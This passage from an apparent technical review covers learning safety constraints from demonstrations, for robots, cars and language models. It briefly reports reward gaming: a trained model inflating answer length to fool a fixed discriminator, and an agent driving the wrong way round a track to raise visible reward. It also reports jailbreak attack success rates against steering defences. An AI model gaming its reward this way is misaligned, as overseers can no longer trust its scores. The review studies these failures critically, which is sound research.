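SafeQIL had a lower cost than Anwar and colleagues' method on every task. VICRL was clearly better than SafeQIL on the circling task, where it earned almost the same reward with a fifth of the cost. VICRL also had the lowest cost on the button and pushing tasks, but its reward on them was the lowest or nearly the lowest. These differences are uncertain because the researchers trained each method only three times, and SafeQIL's cost on the button task had a standard deviation of 73.

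The human demonstrators earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks without incurring any cost, so SafeQIL is safe only relative to the alternatives. Because it treats unfamiliar states as potentially unsafe, it also can't distinguish a forbidden state from one that the demonstrators had no reason to visit. It doesn't produce a rule that people could inspect for such mistakes.

### Alternatives that would have paid more

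*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), which produces a constraint without using a maximum-entropy likelihood. The method is designed for situations where letting a robot violate the constraint during training would be dangerous. It first learns a model of how the robot moves from the demonstrations, then uses that model to obtain two kinds of evidence.

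One method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints. If a small change to the demonstrated movement would increase the reward, something must be preventing it. For example, an expert walking around an obstacle could save time by cutting the corner more closely. If the expert doesn't do this, the boundary is probably where the expert walks. The method trains a network whose output is positive for forbidden states, and adjusts it until the constraint and the robot's dynamics together explain why the expert didn't make such improvements. To keep the training stable, it checks each step separately and ignores how the conditions at one step depend on the next.

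The KKT conditions provide little information about places far from the demonstrations, so the program also takes 24 consecutive demonstrated steps and simulates 64 variants with random changes to the actions. For each variant, it adds the simulated reward to an estimate of the reward the robot could get afterwards. If a variant has a higher total than the expert's own actions do in simulation, the program trains the network to mark that variant as forbidden.

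Chou, Berenson and Ozay used this argument from better routes in 2018. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is perfect and the model and value estimates are exact, a variant with higher reward must break the constraint at some point. The proof doesn't establish where, and the program raises the network's average output over the whole variant, so it may also mark harmless states as forbidden. In Zhang and colleagues' checks, a large share of the states on the selected variants were in fact forbidden.

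They first tried a simpler version in which only one number in the rule was unknown. From a single demonstration, the program estimated the half-cheetah's position limit as −2.98, when the true limit was −3. For an ant with the same limit, it estimated −2.05, which would stop the robot too early.

The full method, CF-KKT, was tested on finding the shapes of obstacles in four two-dimensional mazes. The main baseline was ICSDICE, which learns a constraint from the expert's data and from recordings that may contain violations. Zhang and colleagues divided the area where the learned and true forbidden regions overlap by the total area they together cover, so a perfect match scores 1. CF-KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. When a planner used the learned maps to steer to a goal, the share of time steps inside the true obstacles fell in every maze, including from 17.4 to 4.2 per cent in one and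 from 14.0 to 8.0 per cent in another.

The next experiments used five robot tasks. The table gives the average number of time steps, out of 1,000, on which the final policy broke the rule. SMODICE is an imitation method that the researchers adapted to mark states as unsafe.

| Robot and limit | SMODICE | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 86.8 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 124.2 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
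| Hopper, foot angle | 82.9 | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 313.1 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, forward speed | 37.6 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT reduced violations relative to ICSDICE on all five tasks, by 35 to 97 per cent. SMODICE broke the walker's speed limit less often but earned much less reward. The improvement was largest for the ant's speed limit, where the robot earns more reward by going faster, so higher-reward variants tend to break the rule directly. The half-cheetah's position responds only gradually to a change in its actions, which makes violations harder to find in a short simulation.

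Zhang and colleagues trained the constraint network only on safe demonstrations, whereas the baselines also used 200,000 recorded steps that might include violations. But to keep the comparison fair, they used those recordings to train the final policies for every method, including their own, CF-KKT. The robot results therefore don't show how well CF-KKT would work without unsafe data.

They also didn't compare the full method with a maximum-entropy one. In a side experiment on the half-cheetah, the KKT part alone led to fewer violations and more reward than MECL and performed about as well as GACL.

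CF-KKT depends more on a competent demonstrator than the maximum-entropy methods do. Maximum-entropy models allow for some inefficient choices, but if an expert takes a needless detour, CF-KKT treats the direct route as forbidden because it has a higher reward. The method also needs an accurate task reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict it, violations of the ant's joint limit rose from 15 to 89 steps per 1,000. Training the network to match the reward's slope as well as its value reduced violations only to 67.

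## Whether a learned rule holds for new tasks and new dynamics

Most of the robots in the last section were tested on the task the demonstrators had performed. A household robot would need its rules to hold for other tasks too. If it learns from demonstrations of making toast that it must not break plates, it should follow the same rule when it washes up. Kim, Swamy and colleagues use a similar kitchen example in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* to motivate a method that infers one rule from several tasks.

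People making toast have no reason to touch the sink, so a method that scores bans by the alternatives they remove will ban touching it, just as it banned harmless tiles on a grid. If the robot's next task were washing plates, this rule would keep the plates safe but prevent the robot from doing the task.

### Several tasks, one rule

Recordings of someone washing up remove the ban on the sink, because the demonstrator uses it. They also give better evidence about the plates, since washing up offers many more chances to break one.

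Kim and colleagues set up the search as a game between two programs, a policy player and a constraint player. For each task, the policy player finds the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint. The constraint player then looks for a cost function c that separates these policies from the demonstrators as sharply as possible. Apart from a regulariser, it maximises

Σ (J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c)),

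where J is the average total cost, πₖ is the learner's policy for task k and πₖᴱ is the demonstrator's. The sum covers all the tasks and all the policies tried so far. The constraint player may use only costs under which every demonstrator is safe.

Suppose an unconstrained robot making toast touches the sink 0.5 times and breaks 0.3 plates per attempt on average, while the demonstrators do neither. With toast alone, a penalty of 1 for touching the sink scores 0.5 and a penalty of 1 for breaking a plate scores 0.3, so the constraint player picks the sink penalty. Now add washing up, where the robot breaks 2 plates per session and the demonstrators break none. The demonstrators use the sink to wash up, which rules out a penalty for touching it, and the penalty for breaking a plate scores 2.3 across both tasks.

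Each task has its own multiplier, which sets how heavily the shared cost counts against that task's reward. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* shows why one fixed penalty is not enough, using an example that can be adapted to a robot with two arms. Suppose each motor overheats if its arm does more than half the work, so only an even split is safe. In one chore both arms earn the same reward, and in another the left arm earns 1 more. A penalty can make the even split optimal only by cancelling this difference, which is 0 in the first chore and 1 in the second, so no single penalty works for both. Multipliers of 0 and 1 on a shared cost for using the left arm make the even split optimal in both. However, using only the left arm then earns the same penalised reward, so a robot that only maximises that reward might still overheat a motor.

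Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) also examine whether the reward can represent the constraint in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They report a trade-off between a simpler method and one that generalises better.

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, some learned constraint leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and violates the true rule by almost no more than the demonstrator does. The demonstrator need not be perfect, but the hypothesis set must contain the true rule. The proof doesn't guarantee that the learned constraint is the true one. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery unrealistic because, by their count, it takes as many different experts as there are state-action pairs. The floor with 21 tiles would need 84 experts.

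Their guarantee for new tasks is easier to meet. Suppose a candidate rule would forbid what an expert does in more than 10 per cent of tasks. Each demonstrated task then has at least a 10 per cent chance of exposing it, so the rule survives K tasks with a probability of at most 0.9ᴷ. The floor has about 2.1 million possible rules. After 167 tasks, the probability that any rule this strict survives is below 5 per cent. (Kim and colleagues' proof uses a looser inequality, which would require 913 tasks.)

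They also bound how much the robot breaks the true rule. Both bounds are averages over tasks from the same source as the demonstrated ones. If the robot learned from everyday chores, the bounds guarantee nothing about how it will pack crockery when the family moves house.

### Ants in a maze

Kim and colleagues first tested single tasks with a simulated ant. One hidden rule limited its speed to 0.75, and another kept it on one side of a sloping line. They specified which measurements mattered and allowed only linear rules, so the program had little more than one number to find for each. From 20 demonstrations, it found the slope of the line to three decimal places and the speed limit to within 0.006. An adapted version of Chou and colleagues' method was off by 0.311 and 0.246. With noise added to the experts' actions, the program no longer recovered the rules exactly, but its policies got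 higher rewards than the experts and were just as safe.

The program could go wrong in far more ways in a maze. The ant could walk through the walls, but each step inside one incurred a cost. There were ten tasks, one for each goal along the right-hand edge, and two starting points on the left. Kim and colleagues compared a constraint learned from one task, two ways of combining ten constraints learned separately, and a constraint learned from all ten tasks together. They printed the results as ten-by-ten maps, so the errors can be counted. All four maps include the 36 real wall cells.

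| Constraint | Open cells marked as wall (of 64) | Goals marked as wall (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 7 |
| Average of ten separate constraints | 16 | 6 |
| Maximum of ten separate constraints | 33 | 10 |
| All ten tasks together | 0 | 0 |

Averaging fails because most tasks don't require reaching another task's goal, so most of the separate constraints forbid it. Taking the maximum is worse because it forbids a cell if even one constraint does. For hard bans, forbidding only the cells that all ten constraints forbid would make more sense, but Kim and colleagues don't show that map.

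The joint result is impressive, but the researchers evaluated the program on the same ten tasks it learned from. The map was correct, so an eleventh task would probably have gone well too. In a larger building, though, ten tasks might leave whole corridors unvisited.

### Safe behaviour without known goals

Kim and colleagues assume that the observer knows the reward for every task. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* drops this assumption with CoCoRL. CoCoRL represents each demonstrator's policy by its feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng did, and assumes that every unknown rule limits a weighted sum of those expectations.

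If two policies obey such a limit, so does any mixture of them. A robot that flips a coin before each job to choose between the two policies has an average cost halfway between theirs, which can't exceed the limit because neither policy's cost does. This holds whatever the weights and the limit are. In feature space, the mixtures of all the demonstrated policies fill their *convex hull*, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Any policy inside the hull is safe, even if nobody demonstrated it, because its cost depends only on its features.

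Suppose two features matter in the kitchen, the minutes per hour the robot spends moving fast near plates and the minutes per hour it spends carrying them. The true rule, which the observer doesn't know, is that the two may total at most 8. Demonstrators supply the points (0, 0) for sweeping, (6, 2) for making toast and (2, 6) for washing up, so the hull is a triangle with these corners.

| New behaviour | Fast movement | Carrying | Inside the triangle | Obeys the true rule |
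|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half toast, half washing up | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Calmer toast-making | 5 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Hurried washing-up | 5 | 5 | No | No |

CoCoRL excludes the calmer toast-making even though it involves less of both features than the demonstrated version. Less of a feature is not always safer. The demonstrations also fit a rule that fast movement may last at most three times as long as carrying, and the calmer toast-making would break that rule. The paper proves that for every policy outside the hull, some rule forbids it and allows all the demonstrations, so no method can guarantee a larger safe set without further assumptions.

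A maximum-likelihood search has no such guarantee. If its list contained only limits of 10, 15 and 20 on the total, it would choose 10 and allow the hurried washing-up. If the list contained every combination of linear limits, it would choose the hull, at least for demonstrators who pick whole policies as the maximum-entropy model describes. CoCoRL therefore adopts the strictest rule in its hypothesis set, which Scobee and Sastry tried to avoid. The rule remains usable because it also allows mixtures.

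CoCoRL works without a rationality parameter, but it requires every demonstrator to be safe. One careless demonstrator at (12, 0) would extend the convex hull to include (9, 1), which violates the true rule.

The features also have to capture the danger. Suppose one demonstrator goes a metre to the left of a stack of plates, another goes a metre to the right, and sideways position is the only feature. Their average position is zero. A robot that drives straight into the plates also has an average of zero, so it would count as safe. Adding contact with plates as a feature would correct this.

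In practice the observer has to estimate the averages from recordings. The paper states how many are enough, but its proof omits a square. With two features, one limit, three demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, the total cost is at most 10. The printed formula then requires 164 recordings per demonstrator to keep any excess over the limit below 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence, but a corrected version requires 819.

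In tests on ten-by-ten grids with 20 goals and limits on how often a walker could enter ten of the cells, CoCoRL was consistently safe, both with new goals and without the random slips that had affected the demonstrators. None of three methods based on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning was safe, even one that knew the demonstrators' rewards. Replaying the best demonstrated policy was safe on the original grid but not without the slips, because the same policy then visited the limited cells at a different rate. CoCoRL's limits apply to how often cells are visited, so they still hold under new dynamics, although some changes could leave no policy that meets them.

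The second test used a simulated road junction. In one version, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left or right and then drove straight on. In another, it learned among cautious drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. It stayed safe in both, but needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When its optimiser couldn't find a policy inside the hull, the car waited at the junction, which is safe but earns nothing. The inverse reinforcement learning method usually avoided crashes, since crashes also lowered its reward, but it ignored speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with the reward.

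Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL only replays earlier behaviour and may therefore do very badly on a new task. The objection is fair when the new reward is a weighted sum of the same features and the environment hasn't changed, because the best point in the hull is then always a corner, and every corner is a demonstrated policy. But CoCoRL did much better than replay on the new task in the driving test, which is evidence that the objection doesn't always apply. Finding all the useful corners can still take a great many demonstrations. With ten limits and ten features, the true safe set can have on the order of 100,000 corners.

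### Too close to brake

A change in the robot's own abilities raises a different problem. A car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If it is still moving at that speed 15 metres from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but the driver can no longer prevent a crash. Control engineers distinguish the *failure set*, the states in which the car has already crashed, from the *backward reachable tube*, which also includes every state from which a crash is inevitable.

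*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions constraint inference recovers the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a driver who never hits a wall also never gets within 25 metres of it at a speed that needs 25 metres to stop, because a crash would follow. Adding a ban on the tube would not change the driver's behaviour, so no recording can show whether the driver means to avoid the whole tube or only the wall.

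The proof follows one round of the game. With no constraint yet, the maximum-entropy learner visits every state. The demonstrator chooses in the same way but has to avoid crashing, so the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The constraint player then trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The best possible classifier gives each state the cost

c(s) = log (ρ(s) / ρᴱ(s)),

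where ρ and ρᴱ are how often the learner and the demonstrator visit s. If the learner visits a state twice as often, its cost is 0.69. The cost is infinite only where the demonstrator never goes, which is the tube.

Demonstrators don't visit every safe state, so a learned constraint usually contains the tube plus some safe states. Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrations of many tasks reduce the number of safe states included. The definition of the tube also assumes the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind at the worst moment. A driver who counts on ordinary weather may enter the tube and come out unharmed, so the recording would show those states as allowed.

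To test the theorem, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars that had to get past a round obstacle in gusty wind. The agile car could reverse at a speed of 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest wind could push it (0.85), so it could always back away from an obstacle straight ahead. The clumsy car could reverse at only 0.1 and turned more slowly. The researchers computed each car's tube from the known physics, then ran Kim and colleagues' method on demonstrations of about 200 tasks per car. The learned constraints resembled the computed tubes, and the clumsy car's was clearly larger, although both cars were avoiding the same obstacle. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining mismatch to gaps in the demonstrations.

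If the brakes improve, the learned rule becomes too cautious. Suppose the demonstrators' cars could brake at only 4 metres per second squared, so they needed 50 metres to stop. The rule would still require a new car that can stop in 25 metres to keep 50 metres away.

If the brakes get worse, the danger depends on how the new car uses the rule. Suppose the demonstrators could stop in 25 metres and the new car needs 50. At 30 metres and full speed, the rule allows the new car's state, but the car will crash. A controller that only checks the present state against the rule would therefore be unsafe. A planner that looks ahead with a correct model of the new brakes would start braking at 50 metres, because starting any later leads into the forbidden set.

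Qadri and colleagues argue that even such a planner can be too cautious if the demonstrators' car was only moderately agile. But this doesn't follow if the new car is less capable in every respect. If the demonstrators' car can't escape from a state, the new car can't either, so forbidding that state rules out no safe plan for the new car. The braking distance is 50 metres with or without the learned rule.

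Anwar and colleagues reported that their constraints carried over to robots with different bodies. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since studies of this kind often use agile robots, whose tubes are hardly larger than the failure set. Learning a reward instead would not avoid the difficulty. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a learned reward carries over to new dynamics and constraints only if the observer has recovered it up to an added constant.

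Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from several kinds of vehicle and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. This would help if one vehicle brakes well and another turns well, because each can escape from states where the other can't. But if the vehicles differ only in their brakes, the result is just the tube of the vehicle with the best brakes.

They also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. Cho and colleagues did something similar for peg insertion. They learned a rule about stable contact in simulation and had a real robot follow it in new settings, although they report only a qualitative demonstration.

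Engineers sometimes want the tube itself, for example to build a *safety filter*, which passes on a controller's commands but changes them as little as possible when they would lead to failure. The filter has to act before failure becomes inevitable. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then trains a filter on the labels. In four simulations, including a car and a quadrotor, these filters did better than two earlier methods and about as well as filters trained on the true labels.

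Yang and Sibai's experts suited the method because each departed from a known controller only when safety required it. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that if an expert departs from the controller for another reason, the program will mark some safe states as unsafe. For example, if a driver avoided the motorway to take a scenic route, the program would infer that the motorway was unsafe.

### Demonstrators with different aims

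CoCoRL can work without information about what each demonstrator wants, but the recordings that belong together must already be grouped. Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), which Shah and colleagues tested on the walkers who preferred grass or rock, takes an unlabelled mixture of recordings. It assumes that everyone obeys the same hard constraints and that there are K types of walker, each with its own reward weights.

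The program alternates between sorting the walks by type and updating its model. If a walk has a probability of 0.03 under the grass-lovers' weights and 0.01 under the rock-lovers', and both types are equally common, the program assigns it 75 per cent to the grass-lovers and 25 per cent to the rock-lovers. It then updates each type's weights with the usual gradient, counting each walk in proportion to its assignment. Finally, it searches greedily for bans on unvisited tiles, using the combined likelihood of all the walks.

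Evidence for a ban should be stronger when the demonstrators have different aims. If only demonstrators who prefer rock avoid a grassy tile, their preference explains it, but if those who prefer grass also avoid it, a ban becomes more plausible.

On a five-by-five grid, MOCI's constraint map had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a greedy search that took the reward as given and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. For a map of yes-or-no bans, 0.027 means 2.7 per cent of the tiles are wrong. Most of this improvement probably didn't come from separating the two types of walker. Shah and colleagues also ran MOCI with a single type on the same kind of mixed data, 50 times with different samples.

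| Measure | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of inferred bans that were real | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Share of real bans found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Average log-likelihood per walk | −203.732 | −203.699 |

The gain from adding the second type is small compared with the variation between samples. It makes a record of twenty walks only about twice as probable. Grass and rock may have mattered too little on this grid for the second type to help much. The benefit could be larger where people's aims make their choices differ much more, as in Shah and colleagues' proposed application to cancer treatment, where some patients put survival first and others quality of life.

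Learning the preferences along with the rule also makes it hard again to tell a dislike from a ban, since MOCI gave both types a negative weight for water and also banned the water tiles. The user must choose the number of types in advance, and the method handles only hard bans.

MOCI, CoCoRL and Kim and colleagues' method all assume that the demonstrators share one rule. Recordings of city traffic might include an ambulance that drives through red lights. MOCI could assign the ambulance driver separate preferences, but the rule it inferred would still have to allow everyone to drive through red lights.

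## Safety rules for language models learned from examples

Many safety rules for language models concern the text the models write, rather than actions in a place that can be mapped, as with drivers and robots. For example, a company might want a chatbot to answer children more cautiously than adults, and might find it easier to collect good answers than to state the rule behind them. To apply inverse reinforcement learning to such answers, researchers model writing as a Markov decision process.

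Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, describe text generation in the usual way, as a sequence of states and actions. The state is the text so far, including the user's question. The action is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The transition adds that token to the end of the text, and a special token ends the trajectory. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token.

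In a language model, each action adds a token and has only one outcome, so the complications of random outcomes don't arise. The difficulty is the number of states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of just 20 tokens. On a road map, different routes meet at the same junctions, so one value per junction is enough. Two texts that differ anywhere stay different however they continue, so an exact soft Bellman backup would need a separate value for every possible text.

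The decision diagrams of Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoided a similar explosion only because a few bits of memory were enough to check the rule. Nobody has a comparably small test for whether an answer is harmful. A program can easily compute the probability that a language model will write a particular text, but it can't compute the partition function for a new reward, which is a sum over all texts.

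### Telling demonstrations from the model's own answers

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, a method that avoids the sum. PARED treats a whole response as a single action and describes it with eight features: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the proportions of five automatically identified topics, and the length. Another language model, Gemma 3 27B, provides the two scores.

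A *discriminator* then estimates the probability D that a response is a demonstration and not one of the model's own answers:

D = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · u + b))).

Here u contains the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, w contains the 44 corresponding weights, and b is a constant. The reward is log D, so it is −0.22 for a response with D = 0.8 and −1.61 for one with D = 0.2.

The gradient for the weights is

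E[(1 − D)u] over demonstrations − E[Du] over the model's answers.

When all the weights are zero, D is one half everywhere and the gradient is half the difference between the two averages of u. This has the same "observed minus expected" form as in the taxi model, but the expected features come from answers the language model wrote, so the program doesn't need a partition function.

The weights also mean something different. The taxi model's weights keep their values once the averages match, because they represent the drivers' preferences. If the averages matched under PARED, the best weights would be zero, as the discriminator would have nothing left to separate. PARED's weights therefore describe how the demonstrations differ from the model's answers. If both always refused to explain how to make a weapon, the weights would give no sign that refusing matters. (In practice they don't vanish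 completely, because half of the fitting data always comes from the first round.)

The program trains the language model to maximize this reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. For a fixed reward r, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r/β). This is the maximum-entropy form with the starting model as the baseline. But PARED never uses this distribution to calculate the likelihood of the demonstrations, so it cannot rank candidate rules by likelihood.

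Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from a language model, GPT-5.1, which answered 2,000 prompts twice, once under instructions for adult users and once under stricter instructions for children. Wiliński and colleagues fitted a separate discriminator for each audience and trained one small model to serve both. For testing, another language model compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience. The table shows how often the trained model won, excluding ties.

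| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Copying, then preferring demonstrations to saved answers | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Copying, then maximising the two scores directly | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Copying, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

PARED improved on copying alone for both models. For Gemma, though, simply maximising helpfulness and harmlessness worked better, without any learned weights.

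People can read PARED's reward, and doing so exposed a fault. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once and left it fixed. Its weights on length were positive for both audiences. During training, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored the model's answers as more expert-like than GPT-5.1's about 92 per cent of the time. Refitting the discriminator as the model changed kept answers near 648 tokens. Even 44 weights take care to interpret, because the effect of length depends on the other features. For children, extra length added more to the reward in answers with a high harmlessness score and less in those with a high helpfulness score.

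Nobody tested whether the reward matched the instructions given to GPT-5.1, and there is reason to doubt that it did. The discriminators scored a random GPT-5.1 demonstration above a random answer from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, 87.5 per cent of the time. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the special instructions and one without, the figure was 67.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Much of the original signal may therefore have come from GPT-5.1's general style. Also, when Qwen had already copied the demonstrations, PARED moved its answers further from them in the eight features, even as its win rate rose. The higher win rate is good evidence that the answers improved, at least by the judge's standards, but not that PARED inferred the rule correctly.

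PARED also can't discover a new kind of harm. It can learn how much weight to give the harmlessness score, but Gemma already determines what that score measures.

### Linear limits on internal features

Chen and colleagues look for limits inside the language model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Their method, Safety Polytope (SaP), converts the activations at one layer into 16,384 features, most of them close to zero, and learns K linear limits:

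φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ, for k = 1, …, K.

Here f is the list of features, φₖ contains the weights in limit k, and ξₖ is that limit's threshold. Text counts as safe if it satisfies every limit. Together the limits enclose a region with flat sides, called a *polytope*.

The idea comes from CoCoRL, which bounds a safe set using only safe demonstrations, but SaP needs examples labelled safe and unsafe. Training pushes safe examples inside every limit and each unsafe example outside at least one. For the main experiments, the researchers attacked each model with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and labelled the answers by whether the attack had succeeded. They labelled every token in an unsafe answer "unsafe", including harmless words such as "the".

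CoCoRL's guarantee doesn't apply to SaP, because it covers averages over a policy and SaP uses activations, which are not such averages. A point halfway between two safe sets of activations is not guaranteed to produce safe text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SaP lacks a rigorous theory.

When the model is about to write a token outside the region, SaP searches for the smallest change to the activations that brings it back inside. Suppose there were only two features, with the limit f₁ + f₂ ≤ 1 and current values of 0.8 and 0.5. Lowering the first to 0.5 would be enough. In practice, SaP takes 100 gradient steps that penalise violations, so it may not satisfy every limit exactly. It does not change the model's weights.

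The table shows the average success rate of nine attack methods, and scores on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Exam, before | Exam, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

Qwen2's average includes an attack that adapts its prompts to the model and worked every time, with or without SaP. Across the other eight attacks, SaP cut the success rate from 18.5 to 0.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues also report that steering often made Ministral's answers to attacks incoherent. Incoherent answers are harmless, but most people would not want a safety rule to produce them.

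Another experiment tested the learned region more directly by having the program write "Sorry", instead of steering the model, whenever a token fell outside the region. This stopped nearly all attacks on Ministral, but its exam score dropped from 63.4 to 28.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so the region must have excluded many harmless exam answers. The steered model probably kept its score because small changes to the activations seldom changed which option it chose.

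People can interpret the limits only partly, and only after they are learned. The weights mean little to a reader, so the researchers trained SaP on labelled conversations and looked at which texts broke which limit. One limit responded most strongly to bullying, another to sexual content and a third to kidnapping, although the only training labels were "safe" and "unsafe". This helps with auditing but doesn't establish where each limit should be. The researchers checked the limits against held-out labels and attacks, not against a known rule.

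### Rules in words

A rule written in ordinary language would be easier to inspect. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes learning such rules with an objective based on maximum causal entropy, which raises the probability of good demonstrations and lowers that of bad ones. In the paper's much narrower experiment, an agent crossed a five-by-five grid described in text. The program used runs labelled good or bad to learn a table of 100 violation probabilities, one for each move from each cell, but it produced no rule in words.

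The table gave high probabilities to moves into the danger cells, but it also slightly raised the probabilities for some safe moves. Before the researchers added a second danger cell, the agent reached the goal safely in 20.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 16.1 per cent without a constraint. A version using a small language model never entered a danger cell but succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, while the same model with a hand-written constraint succeeded 90 per cent of the time. The lack of violations is weak evidence by itself, because an agent that stood still would also have none. The proposal may be worth pursuing, but so far there is little evidence that it works for language.

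Two other methods do produce written rules by proposing candidates and testing or revising them. Neither learns from demonstrations alone, and neither uses a maximum-entropy likelihood.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) describes EPO-Safe, a method in which a language model learns from its own mistakes. The model plans a route through a small grid and receives an unexplained warning after each dangerous step. After three attempts, it reviews the results and rewrites its list of rules, and only this list carries over to the next round. The warnings come from an existing hidden score, so someone or something must already be able to recognise danger.

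In one grid, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it down gives the shortest route and a visible reward of 45, but traps the box in a corner, which lowers the hidden score to 35. A detour that pushes the box sideways scores 43 on both measures. After one round, the model wrote that boxes, marked X, are "directionally hazardous: entering from the north is dangerous", and that entering from the west is safe.

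This rule is easy to read and predicts the warnings on that grid. Gallego considers it correct reasoning about the hazard, but it doesn't explain that the hazard exists because a box in a corner can't be retrieved. In a room where a push from the west would trap the box, following the rule would lead to that mistake. Gallego tested the rules only in the environments that produced them.

Across five grids and three repetitions, the median number of warnings in the final round was zero for both language models. One grid was easy because the models' first plans were usually safe. False alarms after half of all safe steps reduced the hidden score by 15 per cent on average, and by 59 per cent in the most sensitive grid. Gallego did not test missed warnings, which could be worse, because without a warning the model would have no basis for writing a rule about the danger.

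Gallego also argues that reviewing the visible reward alone makes behaviour less safe. In a boat-racing grid, one model began with a safe route and ended up going the wrong way round the track. But the prompts for this comparison included "No safety warnings" after every attempt, even the dangerous ones. The model therefore received false safety information rather than none, which may explain part of the decline.

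*Constitutional AI* trains a language model using a list of written principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) infers such principles from judgements. Its data are pairs of answers, each labelled with the one a person or program preferred. A language model proposes principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group and asks a language model which answer each principle favours in every pair. It then discards principles that apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs and ranks the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones.

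This score favours broad principles, much as the likelihood favours broad bans. In 5,115 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, "prefer overly lengthy answers" applied to 97.1 per cent of pairs and was right on 57.1 per cent of those. "Prefer numbered lists" applied to only 45.5 per cent of pairs but was right on 62.3 per cent of those. The first has a net score of about 705 and the second about 572, so the less accurate principle ranks higher.

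Findeis and colleagues tested the method on known rules by building sets of 30 pairs, each set based on three principles, such as preferring cats to dogs and green to blue. The principles the program found often closely matched the real ones. For human judgements, the researchers had no known principles to compare against, so they could measure only how well a constitution reproduced the choices. They warn that several constitutions may do so equally well. For example, people who chose longer answers may have wanted more information without caring about length.

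Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found that even a fixed constitution does not settle what to choose, because a list of principles does not specify what to do when they conflict. When a language model applied the whole list at once, its choices matched a simple majority vote of the principles only 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Rewriting weak principles using examples where they had failed raised this agreement to 78 per cent, but did little to make different language models agree on which answer a principle favoured. They still agreed only 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for one model asked the same question twice.

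## Gradient search and exhaustive ranking on the same problem

Some of the methods above rank a list of candidate rules, and others adjust penalties in small steps. Researchers have mostly tried the two kinds on different problems, so it's hard to tell how much the choice of search matters. A problem with three routes is small enough to solve both ways by hand.

Suppose a driver can reach work by route A, B or C, which have rewards of −2, −3 and −4. In ten recorded trips, the driver took B seven times, C three times and A never. β is 1, and an observer wants to know whether one of the routes is forbidden.

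### Ranking four rules

The list has four entries: "no rule", "no A", "no B" and "no C". With no rule, the partition function is

Z = exp(−2) + exp(−3) + exp(−4) = 0.2034,

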